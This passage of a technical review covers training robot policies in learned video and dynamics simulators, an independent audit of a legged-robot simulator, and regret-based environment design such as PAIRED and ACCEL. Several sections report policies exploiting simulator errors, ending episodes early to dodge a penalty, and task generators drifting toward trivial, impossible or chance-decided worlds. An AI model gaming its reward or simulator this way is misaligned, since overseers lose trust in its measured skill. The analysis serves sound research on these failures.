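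Not every video model behaves this way. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) presents examples in which its simulator correctly shows failures after faulty actions. Zhang and colleagues report similar examples from a version of Prophet fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, although its earlier training used a much larger mixture of robot data. Because these videos were selected, they don't establish how often either model depicts failure when it should.

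In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this rate. They changed the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing too early, and executed the altered sequences to see which failed. They then tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts actions, future images and a value for the expected outcome. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it gave 79% of the failed sequences a value above 0.5. Its values separated successes from failures no better than chance.

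Fine-tuning on these altered sequences, both failed and successful, reduced the figure to 30%, and across four repetitions it ranged from 30% to 43%. The chance that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure rose from about 50% to 74%. But it wrongly marked 38% of successes as failures, compared with 31% for a model fine-tuned for equally long on the original data.

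Reduced optimism alone is a poor measure of repair. On a group of longer tasks, the repaired model gave high values to only 2.5% of failures, but it also marked 99.4% of successes as failures. A policy trained on these values would have almost no successes to learn from.

The type of failure data also mattered. With the same number of failures, altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successful and failed actions, compared with 0.014 for the policy's own failures. This is probably because an altered demonstration shares its starting point with a success, so only the actions can account for the different outcomes. Refitting normally adds the policy's own failures, so it may correct this bias slowly.

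Repairing Cosmos Policy's predictions did not make it a better robot controller. Its average task success on LIBERO was 96.6% after the repair and 96.8% after the same amount of fine-tuning on the original data. On another benchmark, 5,000 steps of training on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. The same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so training on failed sequences can also teach it to produce them. Keeping the simulator separate from the policy would avoid this.

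While recording data for Prophet, human operators sometimes moved an object during an attempt. The video model learned this pattern, so in some imagined attempts the object shifts with nobody touching it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model is faithful to its data. But the shift is an error when the model simulates a robot working alone, and a policy that relied on the helpful shift would have learned a spurious skill.

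### Results on physical robots

Jiang and colleagues tested WoVR on two robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task. On the more precise arm, a Franka Panda, WoVR raised average success from 51% to 80%, while WMPO reached 64%. On the AgileX Piper, whose position readings are noisier, WoVR raised it from 16% to 29%, while WMPO reached 19%. Successes at picking up a banana rose from 11 to 26, the clearest gain. Successes at opening a drawer rose only from 14 to 19, a difference that chance could easily produce in 30 trials.

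The table compares each method with its imitation-trained starting policy. The margins are approximate 95% ranges for the gain, calculated from the trial counts assuming independent trials.

| Method and robot tasks | Trials per policy | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR, Franka arm, 3 tasks | 90 | 51 | 80 | 29 ± 13 |
| WoVR, Piper arm, 3 tasks | 90 | 16 | 29 | 13 ± 12 |
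| HaWMPO, 2 tasks | 40 | 68 | 80 | 13 ± 19 |
| MERL, 2 tasks | 40 | 35 | 80 | 45 ± 19 |
| WoVR+, 6 tasks | 120 | 39 | 56 | 17 ± 12 |
| WoVR+, phone packing | 20 | 30 | 75 | 45 ± 28 |
| Prophet, 4 tasks, one of three policies | 240 | 52 | 82 | 30 ± 8 |

Most of these gains are too large to be due to chance, so practice in a video model can teach skills that work on a physical robot. Prophet provides the strongest statistical evidence, and its other two policies also improved, by 25 and 28 points. After training in the video model, one of its policies reliably picked up a bowl from the right, although the human operators had always picked it up from the left in the demonstrations. Its success on that task rose from 52% to 83%.

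The trials are much weaker evidence of which safeguard works best. HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and a version of WoVR in 29. MERL also succeeded in 32 of 40, against 24 for a similar method without trust controls, a suggestive but borderline difference. The margins also don't account for variation between training runs, which can change the result even with many robot trials.

None of these physical trials refitted the video model on attempts by the improved policy. WoVR skipped that step to save time and instead collected data from several stages of imitation training, which exposed the model to a wider range of behaviour. MERL's robot tests used only a fixed set of 50 demonstrations per task. The gains on hardware support training a policy in a video model, but the evidence for refitting the model as the policy improves comes from physics benchmarks.

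A simulator can also be good enough to compare finished policies but not safe to train in, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*. Across six combinations of task and policy, success rates in the WoVR+ video model had a 0.97 correlation with success rates on the real robot. Those policies were fixed, whereas training pushes a policy toward actions that work better in the model than on the robot.

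The researchers who proposed each method also ran its tests, and rival groups got different results for WoVR. In its own paper, WoVR beat direct reinforcement learning by 25 points on LIBERO. In the MERL experiments, which used altered tasks and three training runs per method, it led by less than one point, 77.8% to 77.1%. Chen and colleagues ran WoVR without its refit on LIBERO's Object tasks and reached 49.6%, compared with 76.2% in the original ablation, although both groups started from policies with about 36% success. Differences in training length or data may explain this gap of nearly 27 points, which is far larger than the 2.8-point average lead that HaWMPO reports over WoVR.

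## An audit of one learned simulator for a walking robot

Independent checks of learned simulators are rare because the team that proposes a method usually also tests it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) checked a published system, from its data file to whether policies walked or fell in a separate physics model. Singh is an independent researcher and did most of the work on a 2017 laptop.

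### The robot and its simulator

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. Fifty times a second, its policy receives the robot's motion and a velocity command, and sends a target angle to each joint. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) simulates the robot with a network that takes the last 32 states and actions and predicts the next state, which consists of 45 numbers such as body speed, tilt and joint angles. The network is trained on its own predictions for eight steps in a row, so that it learns to handle its own errors. The policy then trains on 4,096 simulated robots for 100 steps, or two seconds, per update.

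The resulting policies walked on the physical robot without further training. Li and colleagues also found that, early in training, predicted rewards exceeded the true ones because the policy exploited small errors in the learned simulator. Refitting the simulator later brought the predicted and true rewards closer together. The robot failed more than 20 times on average during this stage, so they ran it in a physics simulator to avoid damaging hardware.

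Their follow-up, *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), replaces the refitting with an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's, equal to a weight λ times the disagreement between the simulator's five output heads. A λ of 1 worked. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high imagined rewards but collided or could not walk when run outside the simulator, and at 2 or above, they mostly stood still.

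### How the audit worked

Li and colleagues had released their code, one trained simulator and a file with 10,000 rows of recorded walking. Singh rebuilt the network and compared it with the released code before training anything. The outputs, losses and gradients matched exactly, so a coding error in the rebuilt network is unlikely to explain later differences.

Singh then built a model of the robot in MuJoCo, a physics engine, and fitted it to eight of the ten recorded episodes. Policies trained inside a learned simulator had no access to this physics model until their final test. To check the physics model, Singh also required in advance that a walking policy released by Li and colleagues be able to walk in it. This reference policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes.

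For the main comparisons, Singh registered decision rules before taking the measurements. Each rule specified a statistic and a threshold, and a result counted as "not settled" if its uncertainty range did not clear the threshold. The registration dates come from Singh's own version control. In a companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), Singh withdrew one claim that a rule had been registered in advance, because it was committed 2.9 hours after the runs finished.

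The first physics tests measured policies by the original training reward, which turned out to favour standing still. Two badly damaged simulators produced policies that never moved, and these ranked third and fourth out of nine. Singh therefore introduced a walking score, which at each step is

exp(−(e_v² + e_ω²)/0.25),

where e_v is the error in the robot's speed and direction and e_ω the error in its turning rate. Every step after a fall scores zero. Averaged over 96 episodes, the reference policy scores 0.942 and a motionless robot 0.069. A policy fails if it scores below 0.15.

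### A recording without falls

None of the 10,000 recorded rows contains a fall. The policy learns to avoid falling only if falls cut off its reward, and a second network in the system predicts when an episode ends. Li and colleagues trained their simulator on episodes that ended in falls, but in the released file the column marking these endings is zero in every row. A network fitted to the file can therefore learn only that episodes never end.

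Singh trained policies in three simulators rebuilt from this recording. At most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in only 10% of episodes there, yet its imagined return was 2.07, compared with 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 for the three that always fell. Choosing the policy with the highest imagined return would therefore have selected one that could not stay upright. Part of the difference in returns may come from the uncertainty penalty, which the three rebuilt simulators lacked because each had only one output head.

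The missing falls cannot be the whole explanation. When given the true history leading up to a real fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12% of cases. But the released simulator also missed all eight such falls by its own policy, and policies trained in it could still walk. Singh also found that the failed policies' imagined states and actions lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the reference policy's, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator. The recordings covered few situations, since only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in training were close to a recorded one.

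Adding the penalty did not solve the problem. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads on the same recording and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode.

Li and colleagues had encountered a milder version of this problem with about an hour of recordings from the physical robot, which also contained no falls. They argue that such a simulator needs to be accurate only within a narrow range of motion, provided the penalty keeps the policy there. Their training was still not fully stable, which they attribute mainly to missing labels for ground contact. They recommend adding simulated data that contain these labels.

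*Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that adding simulated failures to the training data for simulators of robot arms reduced the error in predicted object positions by 28%. Policies trained in the improved simulators would not necessarily be better.

### When ending the episode pays best

Singh next generated 6 million transitions in the physics model. About 55% came from the reference policy, 25% from earlier policies (many of which made the robot fall) and the rest from heavy noise or random motion. A five-head simulator trained on these data failed in the opposite way. Over 2,000 updates, its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1, and the policy's walking score in the physics model fell from 0.017 to zero.

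The policy had learned to end each episode at once because the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. Suppose walking earns 1 per step and λ is 1. In the released simulator, the heads disagree by 0.46 on average while the reference policy walks, so each step adds 0.54 and longer episodes earn more reward. In Singh's simulators, the average disagreement was between 1.08 and 2.04. At 1.5, each step subtracts 0.5, so a hundred steps of walking total −50, while ending the episode after one step totals −0.5.

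A badly scaled reward explains why the policy learned to end the episode, but probably not how it ended it so quickly, because a robot that starts upright cannot hit the ground within one 20-millisecond step. The policy had probably also learned actions for which the simulator wrongly predicted an immediate fall, so this failure seems to combine reward misspecification with model exploitation.

Singh also traced part of the trouble to two design mistakes. The training code scaled the 45 state numbers differently from the original, which gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed. Training was far too short, covering about a tenth of the data once. The result is therefore poor evidence of how well a simulator could work if it were properly trained on 6 million transitions.

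The penalty's scale is a problem even in the released simulator. At 100 steps, the heads' disagreement has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the prediction error, so it identifies the less reliable predictions well. But the true value lies within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead and 31 times larger at 100 steps. Because this factor grows during the rollout, no single value of λ can correct it.

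One cause is that the released code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, which stops their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

In another family of simulators, disagreement can shrink as the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of network used in the Dreamer series on four simulated control tasks. Imagined rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the heads agree, even though the real system would have gone elsewhere. If the familiar states also carry high rewards, the simulator overestimates the return, and a penalty on disagreement does little to correct it. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative.

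### Better predictions, worse policies

One-step prediction error had already misled Singh before any policy was involved. A simulator trained only to predict from true recorded states had 10% less error at one step than one trained on its own predictions, but twice as much at 100 steps and five times as much at 368. In a registered test that held out each of the ten episodes once, training on the simulator's own predictions gave lower error at 368 steps on every episode.

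In the last study, Singh fine-tuned copies of the released simulator, which was known to produce walking policies, on data from the physics model. Singh used only the reference policy's walking for some copies and mixed data for others. Singh then trained two policies from scratch in each copy, and a third if only one of them failed. A copy counted as a failure if most of the policies trained in it failed.

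| Learning rate | Fine-tuning steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed | Mean walking scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

At one and eight steps ahead, all 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did, yet 13 failed. Only two copies predicted it better at 100 steps. The released simulator's own policies scored 0.61 and 0.57, so even the two copies with scores near 0.3 had lost about half their value for training. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

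Singh deliberately concentrated the tests near the point where policies stopped walking, so the share of failures is not an estimate of how often fine-tuning does harm. In the robot-arm experiments where refitting helped, the new data came from the policy in training. In this study, Singh collected the new data before the tested policies existed and kept each simulator frozen while those policies trained.

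Singh does not know why the better predictors gave worse policies. Prediction error on recorded walking is a poor measure of the simulator's accuracy in the states a half-trained policy visits, so fine-tuning may have made the simulator worse there. Another possible cause is greater disagreement between the heads, which would have increased the penalty on walking during training. Disagreement rose in every copy except those fine-tuned for five steps on walking data, but Singh has not tested whether it caused the failures.

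### The walk test

Running a trusted policy inside the simulator is a check that takes less compute than training new policies. In this check, which Singh calls the walk test, the reference policy controls the imagined robot, and the tester records how well the robot follows velocity commands, how often it falls and how much the heads' predictions differ.

The test exposed a problem that prediction error had not shown. Singh had trained a second simulator on the 6 million transitions for twice as long as the first. It was more accurate than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the reference policy fell in 39% of the imagined episodes inside it and in none of those inside the released simulator.

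Singh also ranked 19 simulators, the released one and its 18 fine-tuned copies, by the walking scores of the policies trained in them. The rank correlation with this order was 0.84 for the heads' disagreement during the walk test and 0.79 for the reference policy's success at following commands. It was about −0.4 for eight-step prediction error, which therefore ranked the simulators partly in reverse. Both walk-test measures beat prediction error in registered secondary comparisons, but this is weak evidence for them because almost any measure would beat one with a negative correlation.

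Singh warns that the walk test may measure only how far a copy has moved from the original simulator. The published results allow a rough check, using the number of fine-tuning steps multiplied by the learning rate as a crude measure of how much a copy has changed. Ranking the 19 simulators by this product, from least to most changed, gives a correlation of 0.79 with their walking scores. The product therefore does about as well as the walk test, and engineers know it before running any test.

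The earlier simulators provide some further support. Of the released simulator and its eight compressed copies, three produced policies that walk, and the reference policy kept at least 81% of its normal tracking reward in each of them. It kept at most 59% in the other six, and it also did badly in every simulator Singh trained from scratch. But all of these failing simulators differed substantially from the released one, so they cannot separate the two explanations. That would take an independently built simulator that produces walking policies, which Singh never managed to build. Testing a simulator this way also requires a policy that already walks, which a team working on a new robot may not have.

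### Unsettled questions and limits

The audit did not settle its main registered questions about policies. Singh asked whether 100-step prediction error ranks simulators by how well their policies perform. The correlation was 0.23 for the released simulator and its eight compressed copies (95% range −0.87 to 0.81) and 0.16 for the 19 simulators in the fine-tuning study (−0.34 to 0.65). Both ranges include zero as well as strong correlations.

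Two other checks don't need recordings of what the robot did next. The error growth rate measures how quickly a tiny difference between two rollouts grows, and the kinematic residual measures whether predicted joint angles change at the predicted joint speeds. Singh compared how well the growth rate and one-step error rank simulators, and did the same for the residual and eight-step error. In the fine-tuning study, the estimates favoured the growth rate by 0.49 and the residual by 0.75, but both ranges included zero. The ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat 19 closely related simulators as a random sample.

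Singh's tests all concern one robot trotting on flat ground, and none used hardware. The recordings are simulated and the physics model is Singh's own, so a policy that fails there might walk on the real robot. The policies had 500 training updates, compared with 2,500 in the original work, and even the best ones in the compression study fell in 31 to 45% of episodes.

Singh worked alone with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced the results. Singh reports withdrawing nine numbered claims. One mistake was counting 3,200 overlapping test sequences as independent when they came from only four separate stretches of recording.

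The audit doesn't refute the original hardware results, because Li and colleagues did not release the 6 million transitions behind them. Training the rebuilt simulator on those data would help show whether the policies trained in it fell because the public recording is so small and contains no falls.

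## Experiments on generators rewarded by the learner's results

In the robot trials and the audit, the robots practised fixed tasks. A generator also changes the tasks, and if its reward depends on the learner's results, that reward determines which worlds it learns to build. Most experiments use mazes and simple control problems with hand-written physics, so failures come from the choice of worlds and not from wrong dynamics. A level is one configuration, such as one arrangement of walls, and the automatic choice of levels is called unsupervised environment design.

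### What each reward favours

Suppose a generator arranges a room in which a robot must reach the door, and p is the robot's success rate on one layout. If the generator's reward is p, it can get the maximum reward of 1 by leaving the room empty and placing the robot beside the door, so it has no incentive to build anything else. If its reward is 1 − p, it can get the maximum by blocking the door with a wall, and no amount of practice will help the robot.

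Rewarding an intermediate success rate avoids tasks at which the robot always or never succeeds. If p is the success rate, the product p(1 − p) is zero at both extremes and peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, where the formula 1 − |2p − 1| also peaks. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, justify the product as an expected improvement because p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left to improve. This reasoning assumes that practice can raise p.

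The assumption fails for a question with two possible answers if a fresh coin flip decides, on every attempt, which one the grader accepts. Every solver's success rate is then 0.5, so the generator earns the maximum reward while the solver learns nothing, as with the room whose door opens on a coin flip. Language models that write both tasks and answer keys can produce something close to this by mistake.

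Regret handles all these cases correctly if the designers know it. Regret is p* − p, where p* is the best success rate that any policy could reach on the level. It is zero for the empty room (both rates are 1), the walled-off door (both are 0) and the coin flip (both are 0.5). Designers who do not know p* often substitute the best score observed so far. The last column of the table gives the expected value of that estimate after eight attempts.

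| Level | p | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | True regret | Best score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door walled off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Solvable room, half learned | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Solvable room, never yet crossed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the coin flip, all eight attempts fail with a probability of 1 in 256, so the best score is almost always 1 while the average is 0.5. The estimate is therefore 0.496, and more attempts bring it closer to 0.5, although the true value is zero. The coin flip and the half-learned room look the same in any single batch of attempts, but they differ with further training, because p rises in the room and stays the same for the coin flip. Some older methods use this difference by choosing levels according to how much the agent has recently improved on them.

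The estimate also misses the level with the highest true regret. If the robot has never crossed a solvable room, its best score there is zero, the same as in a room whose door is walled off.

### PAIRED and minimax regret

One way to estimate p* is to train a second agent. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) does this with PAIRED, a method that trains three networks together.

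1. The generator builds a maze by placing a start, a goal and up to 50 blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
2. Two agents attempt the maze several times each. The protagonist is the agent that the designers want to train, and the antagonist supplies the comparison.
3. The antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score serves as the estimate of regret.
4. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for a larger difference, and the protagonist for a smaller one.

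An impossible maze gives the generator no reward, because both agents score zero. Discounting also reduces the reward for needlessly hard mazes. If the protagonist fails on both a 5-step and a 20-step route that the antagonist can complete, a discount factor of 0.95 makes the regret 0.77 on the short route and 0.36 on the long one. The generator therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, so the mazes have to become harder as the protagonist improves.

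If all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the generator and the antagonist jointly do as well as they can, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, one that makes its largest regret over all levels as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels and six policies, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, for an average of 80. Training for the highest average would select one of these five, which fails on one level in five. Minimax regret selects the policy that scores 75 everywhere, because its regret never exceeds 25, while each of the others has a regret of 100 on the level where it fails. More generally, if scores divide clearly into successes and failures and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax-regret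 policy does so too.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random block placement and with a minimax generator, which is rewarded more the worse the agent does. The minimax generator built mazes with unreachable goals. They tested the agents on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the minimax generator and none for those trained with random placement. On a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none.

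In a second test, the generator pushed on the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the generator's maximum strength until it matched the robot's own. From then on, the minimax generator kept the robot's reward at zero. PAIRED's generator kept the task possible, and the resulting policy performed better when mass and friction changed.

The guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and as with refitted simulators, training may never reach it or may even stall at the start. When the generator filled the grid square by square instead of placing one object at a time, the routes through the mazes that agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, so both agents score zero everywhere and the generator gets no signal about which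 mazes would be better.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found a different problem on a car-racing task, where PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The generator earns a reward for any difference between the two agents' results, so an accidental difference on an easy track counts as much as one that reflects a missing skill.

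### Replaying and editing levels

Training a generator by reinforcement learning is slow, and selecting from random levels has often worked better. In prioritised level replay, a fixed program generates levels at random, the agent attempts each one, and the system stores the levels with the highest estimated regret for further practice. The stored collection changes with the learner's scores, so it can drift like a trained generator's output, even though no network learns to build levels.

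Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method, then changed the method to strengthen the guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share r of practice is on stored levels, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − r) of the smallest possible value. When r is one half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. Their robust version trains the agent only on stored levels and uses new random levels only for scoring, which removes the 2(1 − r) term. Although the agent learned from less data, it did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

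The proof assumes that the scores equal true regret. In practice the system uses one of two estimates:

- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return so far on the level and subtracts the return that the agent's value network predicts.
- Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceed that network's predictions, and counts disappointing results as zero.

For the coin flip, an accurate prediction of 0.5 gives a first estimate of 0.5 and a second of 0.25. Both estimates are zero for a solvable level that the agent has never solved and expects to fail.

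Random generation also rarely produces an intricate maze. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore introduced ACCEL. It makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a few blocks, and keeps the edited version if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more blocks and longer solutions than the other methods. On mazes designed by people, its typical success rate was close to 100%, while the rate for robust replay stayed below 80%.

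### Do the practical scores measure regret?

Those results show that the methods can train better agents, but not that they do so by finding high-regret levels. Rutherford and colleagues tested this with a simulated wheeled robot that navigates to a goal using a laser range finder. They took an agent trained by prioritised replay, collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with the agent's results on that level.

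Maximum Monte Carlo had a slight positive correlation with the success rate p and no correlation with p(1 − p). Positive value loss had a weak correlation with p(1 − p), but it varied so much that many solved levels also scored highly. On a solvable, deterministic level, true regret is 1 − p, so a score that rises with success ranks levels in roughly the wrong order. Rutherford and colleagues attribute this to poor value predictions, since a robot that observes only its immediate surroundings cannot reliably predict how an attempt will end.

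They also examined the levels each method had stored, averaging over training and three runs. Their own method, sampling for learnability, tries thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p).

| Method and score | Success rate on stored levels (%) | Average p(1 − p), maximum 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, positive value loss | 85 | 0.01 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 84 | 0.02 |
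| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59 | 0.22 |

Most practice under replay and ACCEL therefore went to levels that the agent had already mastered. An average success rate of 84% with an average product of only 0.02 is possible only if the agent solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never. It must have failed almost every time on about one stored level in seven, and some of those levels may have been impossible.

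Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself was to blame by giving a version of their method the true regret. They scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate on the level, and included only solvable levels. This oracle did about as well as sampling for learnability, and both beat replay and ACCEL. When impossible levels were included, the same score did badly because it selected them. Replay also improved when it used p(1 − p) as its score. These comparisons indicate that the problem was how regret was estimated, not the use of regret to choose levels.

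Avoiding levels with extreme success rates mattered more than the exact shape of the score, though the shape still had some effect. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best results, and moving it to 0.99 gave poor ones. Choosing evenly among all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the regret-based methods, but by a smaller margin.

Rutherford and colleagues measured robustness on each agent's own worst levels. They ran every agent ten times on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked the levels where it succeeded least often, and ran it on those again. The second run matters because some levels score low in the first run through bad luck. All methods solved most levels and differed on the hardest few. On the standard hand-designed mazes, most methods did about equally well, and ACCEL did not show the large advantage it had in its original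 tests.

The tests cover only deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. No level resembles the coin flip, so the tests cannot show whether p(1 − p) would fill the collection with levels decided by chance. For tasks with graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward over repeated attempts, but this variance would also be high for a level that gives rewards at random.

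### When the levels hide a chance event

Even exact regret can mislead if it compares the agent with a policy that has information the agent lacks. The coin flip has zero regret because the coin is flipped again on each attempt. If the coin is flipped once and the level keeps the result, some policy gives the right answer on that level every time. The agent's regret is then 0.5, even though no policy can predict the answer to a new level.

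Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their first task, the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent cannot see which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is therefore better, with an average reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

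Selection by regret prevents the agent from learning to choose the banana. While the agent prefers bananas, apple levels have the higher regret, and once it switches to apples, banana levels do. In the experiment, the correct fruit in the training levels swung back and forth, and agents trained with robust replay earned less than agents trained on random levels. When the researchers drew the correct fruit at its true frequency and let the method choose only the room layout, the agent learned to choose the banana and to cross more rooms.

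Jiang and colleagues call the general problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. Changing how often a feature occurs does no harm if the agent can observe the feature, because it can then respond correctly to each case. If the feature is hidden, the agent has to act on how common it expects the feature to be, and training on selected levels teaches it the wrong frequency.

Their second task is a car race on tracks with invisible patches of ice, which cover about 6% of the road on average. They expected regret-based selection to distort the amount of ice and leave the driver either too cautious or too bold. The tracks it selected had less ice than randomly generated ones. Ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret grows with the size of the returns, so those tracks probably had higher regret scores. The table gives average returns on Formula 1 circuits over ten training runs.

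| Choice of training tracks | True mix of ice | 40% ice | 60% ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 581 | 95 | −76 |
| Robust replay | 543 | 43 | −115 |
| Robust replay, ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 | −79 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 |

On the true mix, robust replay did clearly worse than the two corrected versions. It also did worse than random tracks, but that difference could be due to chance. SAMPLR, the researchers' own method, still selects icy tracks for practice but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state, redraws the hidden ice according to its true frequency and the agent's experience so far, and supplies the outcome used for training. This is a form of grounding, because the learner's scores cannot alter the frequency of ice used in the redraw. The method requires a simulator that engineers can reset to any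 state, and knowledge of how common ice is.

### How far the worlds became flattering

None of these experiments rewarded a generator directly for the learner's success, so they don't test the most obvious way to get worlds that make the learner look better than it is. Training still drifted toward such worlds as a side effect of faulty regret estimates. The stored levels that agents solved 84 to 97% of the time are the strongest evidence. Judged by those levels alone, the agents would have seemed nearly perfect, although they still failed on their hardest levels. By comparison, the agent trained by sampling for learnability solved 69% of randomly generated levels, some of which were impossible.

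The shortage of ice suggests the same thing, since the agent practised on easier roads than it would meet. A third sign is more ambiguous. On a large set of puzzle tasks, Rutherford and colleagues found that prioritised replay began with tasks of average complexity, measured by number of rules, and moved to simpler ones as training went on. But sampling for learnability chose tasks with fewer rules than average throughout training and produced better agents, so a simpler task can still be informative.

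The evidence that generators drift toward impossible worlds is stronger. This happened in mazes, on the one-legged robot and in the navigation task, whenever researchers rewarded failure without checking that levels were solvable. The evidence on chance is narrower. The alternating fruit shows that selection can favor a hidden random event, but only arithmetic supports the claim that p(1 − p) selects pure noise. PAIRED's simple racetracks are a separate case, because they made the protagonist look worse than the antagonist rather than better than it really was.

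In these studies, the drift mostly wasted training. It did not inflate the published results, because the researchers tested their agents on levels the method had not selected.

### Adaptive difficulty without a rewarded generator

Designers can also adapt the worlds by a fixed rule, without rewarding the generator. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a platform in which a language model writes code that builds streets and districts in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, learns to walk to a target in them. It learns with its weights fixed, by adding rules to its instructions after failures. One such rule is to turn around first if the target is behind it.

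The platform has eight difficulty levels. Routes lengthen from 4–8 metres at the easiest level to 25–35 metres at the hardest, the agent starts facing further away from the goal, and obstacles fill up to 35% of the walkable area. The platform moves up one level once the average success rate over the last five rounds of 20 attempts each reaches a threshold, which falls from 80% at the easiest level to 45% at the hardest. It never moves down, and a path search confirms that the goal is reachable, so the generator gains nothing from making a world easy or impossible.

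After 500 practice attempts, the agent succeeded in 90% of 329 episodes on a separate navigation benchmark. An agent that practised only at the fourth of the eight levels reached 72%, and an untrained agent reached 50%. The 18-point gain over single-level practice is too large to be explained by the choice of test episodes, but variation between training runs may have contributed to it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adapting to the learner, because the agent with rising difficulty also saw a wider variety of tasks, and variety alone can help. In another experiment on the same platform, raising the number of different environments from 1 to 30 increased a larger model's success rate by 5.5 points, with the amount of practice held fixed. Comparison with an agent that practiced at randomly chosen difficulty levels would separate the two explanations. *SimWorld Studio* lists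 such a condition but reports gains only over the fixed-difficulty and untrained agents.

Hand-written code supplies the physics in all of these experiments. If a learned simulator supplied it, estimated regret would also reflect the simulator's errors. For example, suppose a table spans the whole room, so that no real robot can reach the door. If the antagonist learns to drive through the simulated table in 12 steps and the protagonist does not, estimated regret is 0.54, although true regret is zero. The generator would then get a higher reward for building rooms where the simulator is wrong, and the protagonist would get a higher reward for learning to drive into tables.

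Catching such a room requires testing whether the generated world behaves like the real one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys environments for training language-model agents. It reports that methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well established, but that few researchers have studied how to measure its fidelity, diversity or complexity.

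## Experiments on language models that write their own training tasks

A language model can write tasks in words or code, so it can produce a far wider range of tasks than a program that places walls in a maze. It can also write a question that has no answer, or attach a wrong answer to a good question. The outcome of training therefore depends on where the reference answers come from as well as on what the generator is rewarded for.

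### The proposer-solver loop

Researchers usually call the generator the proposer and the agent the solver. Both normally start as copies of one language model, and in some systems a single network plays both roles under different instructions.

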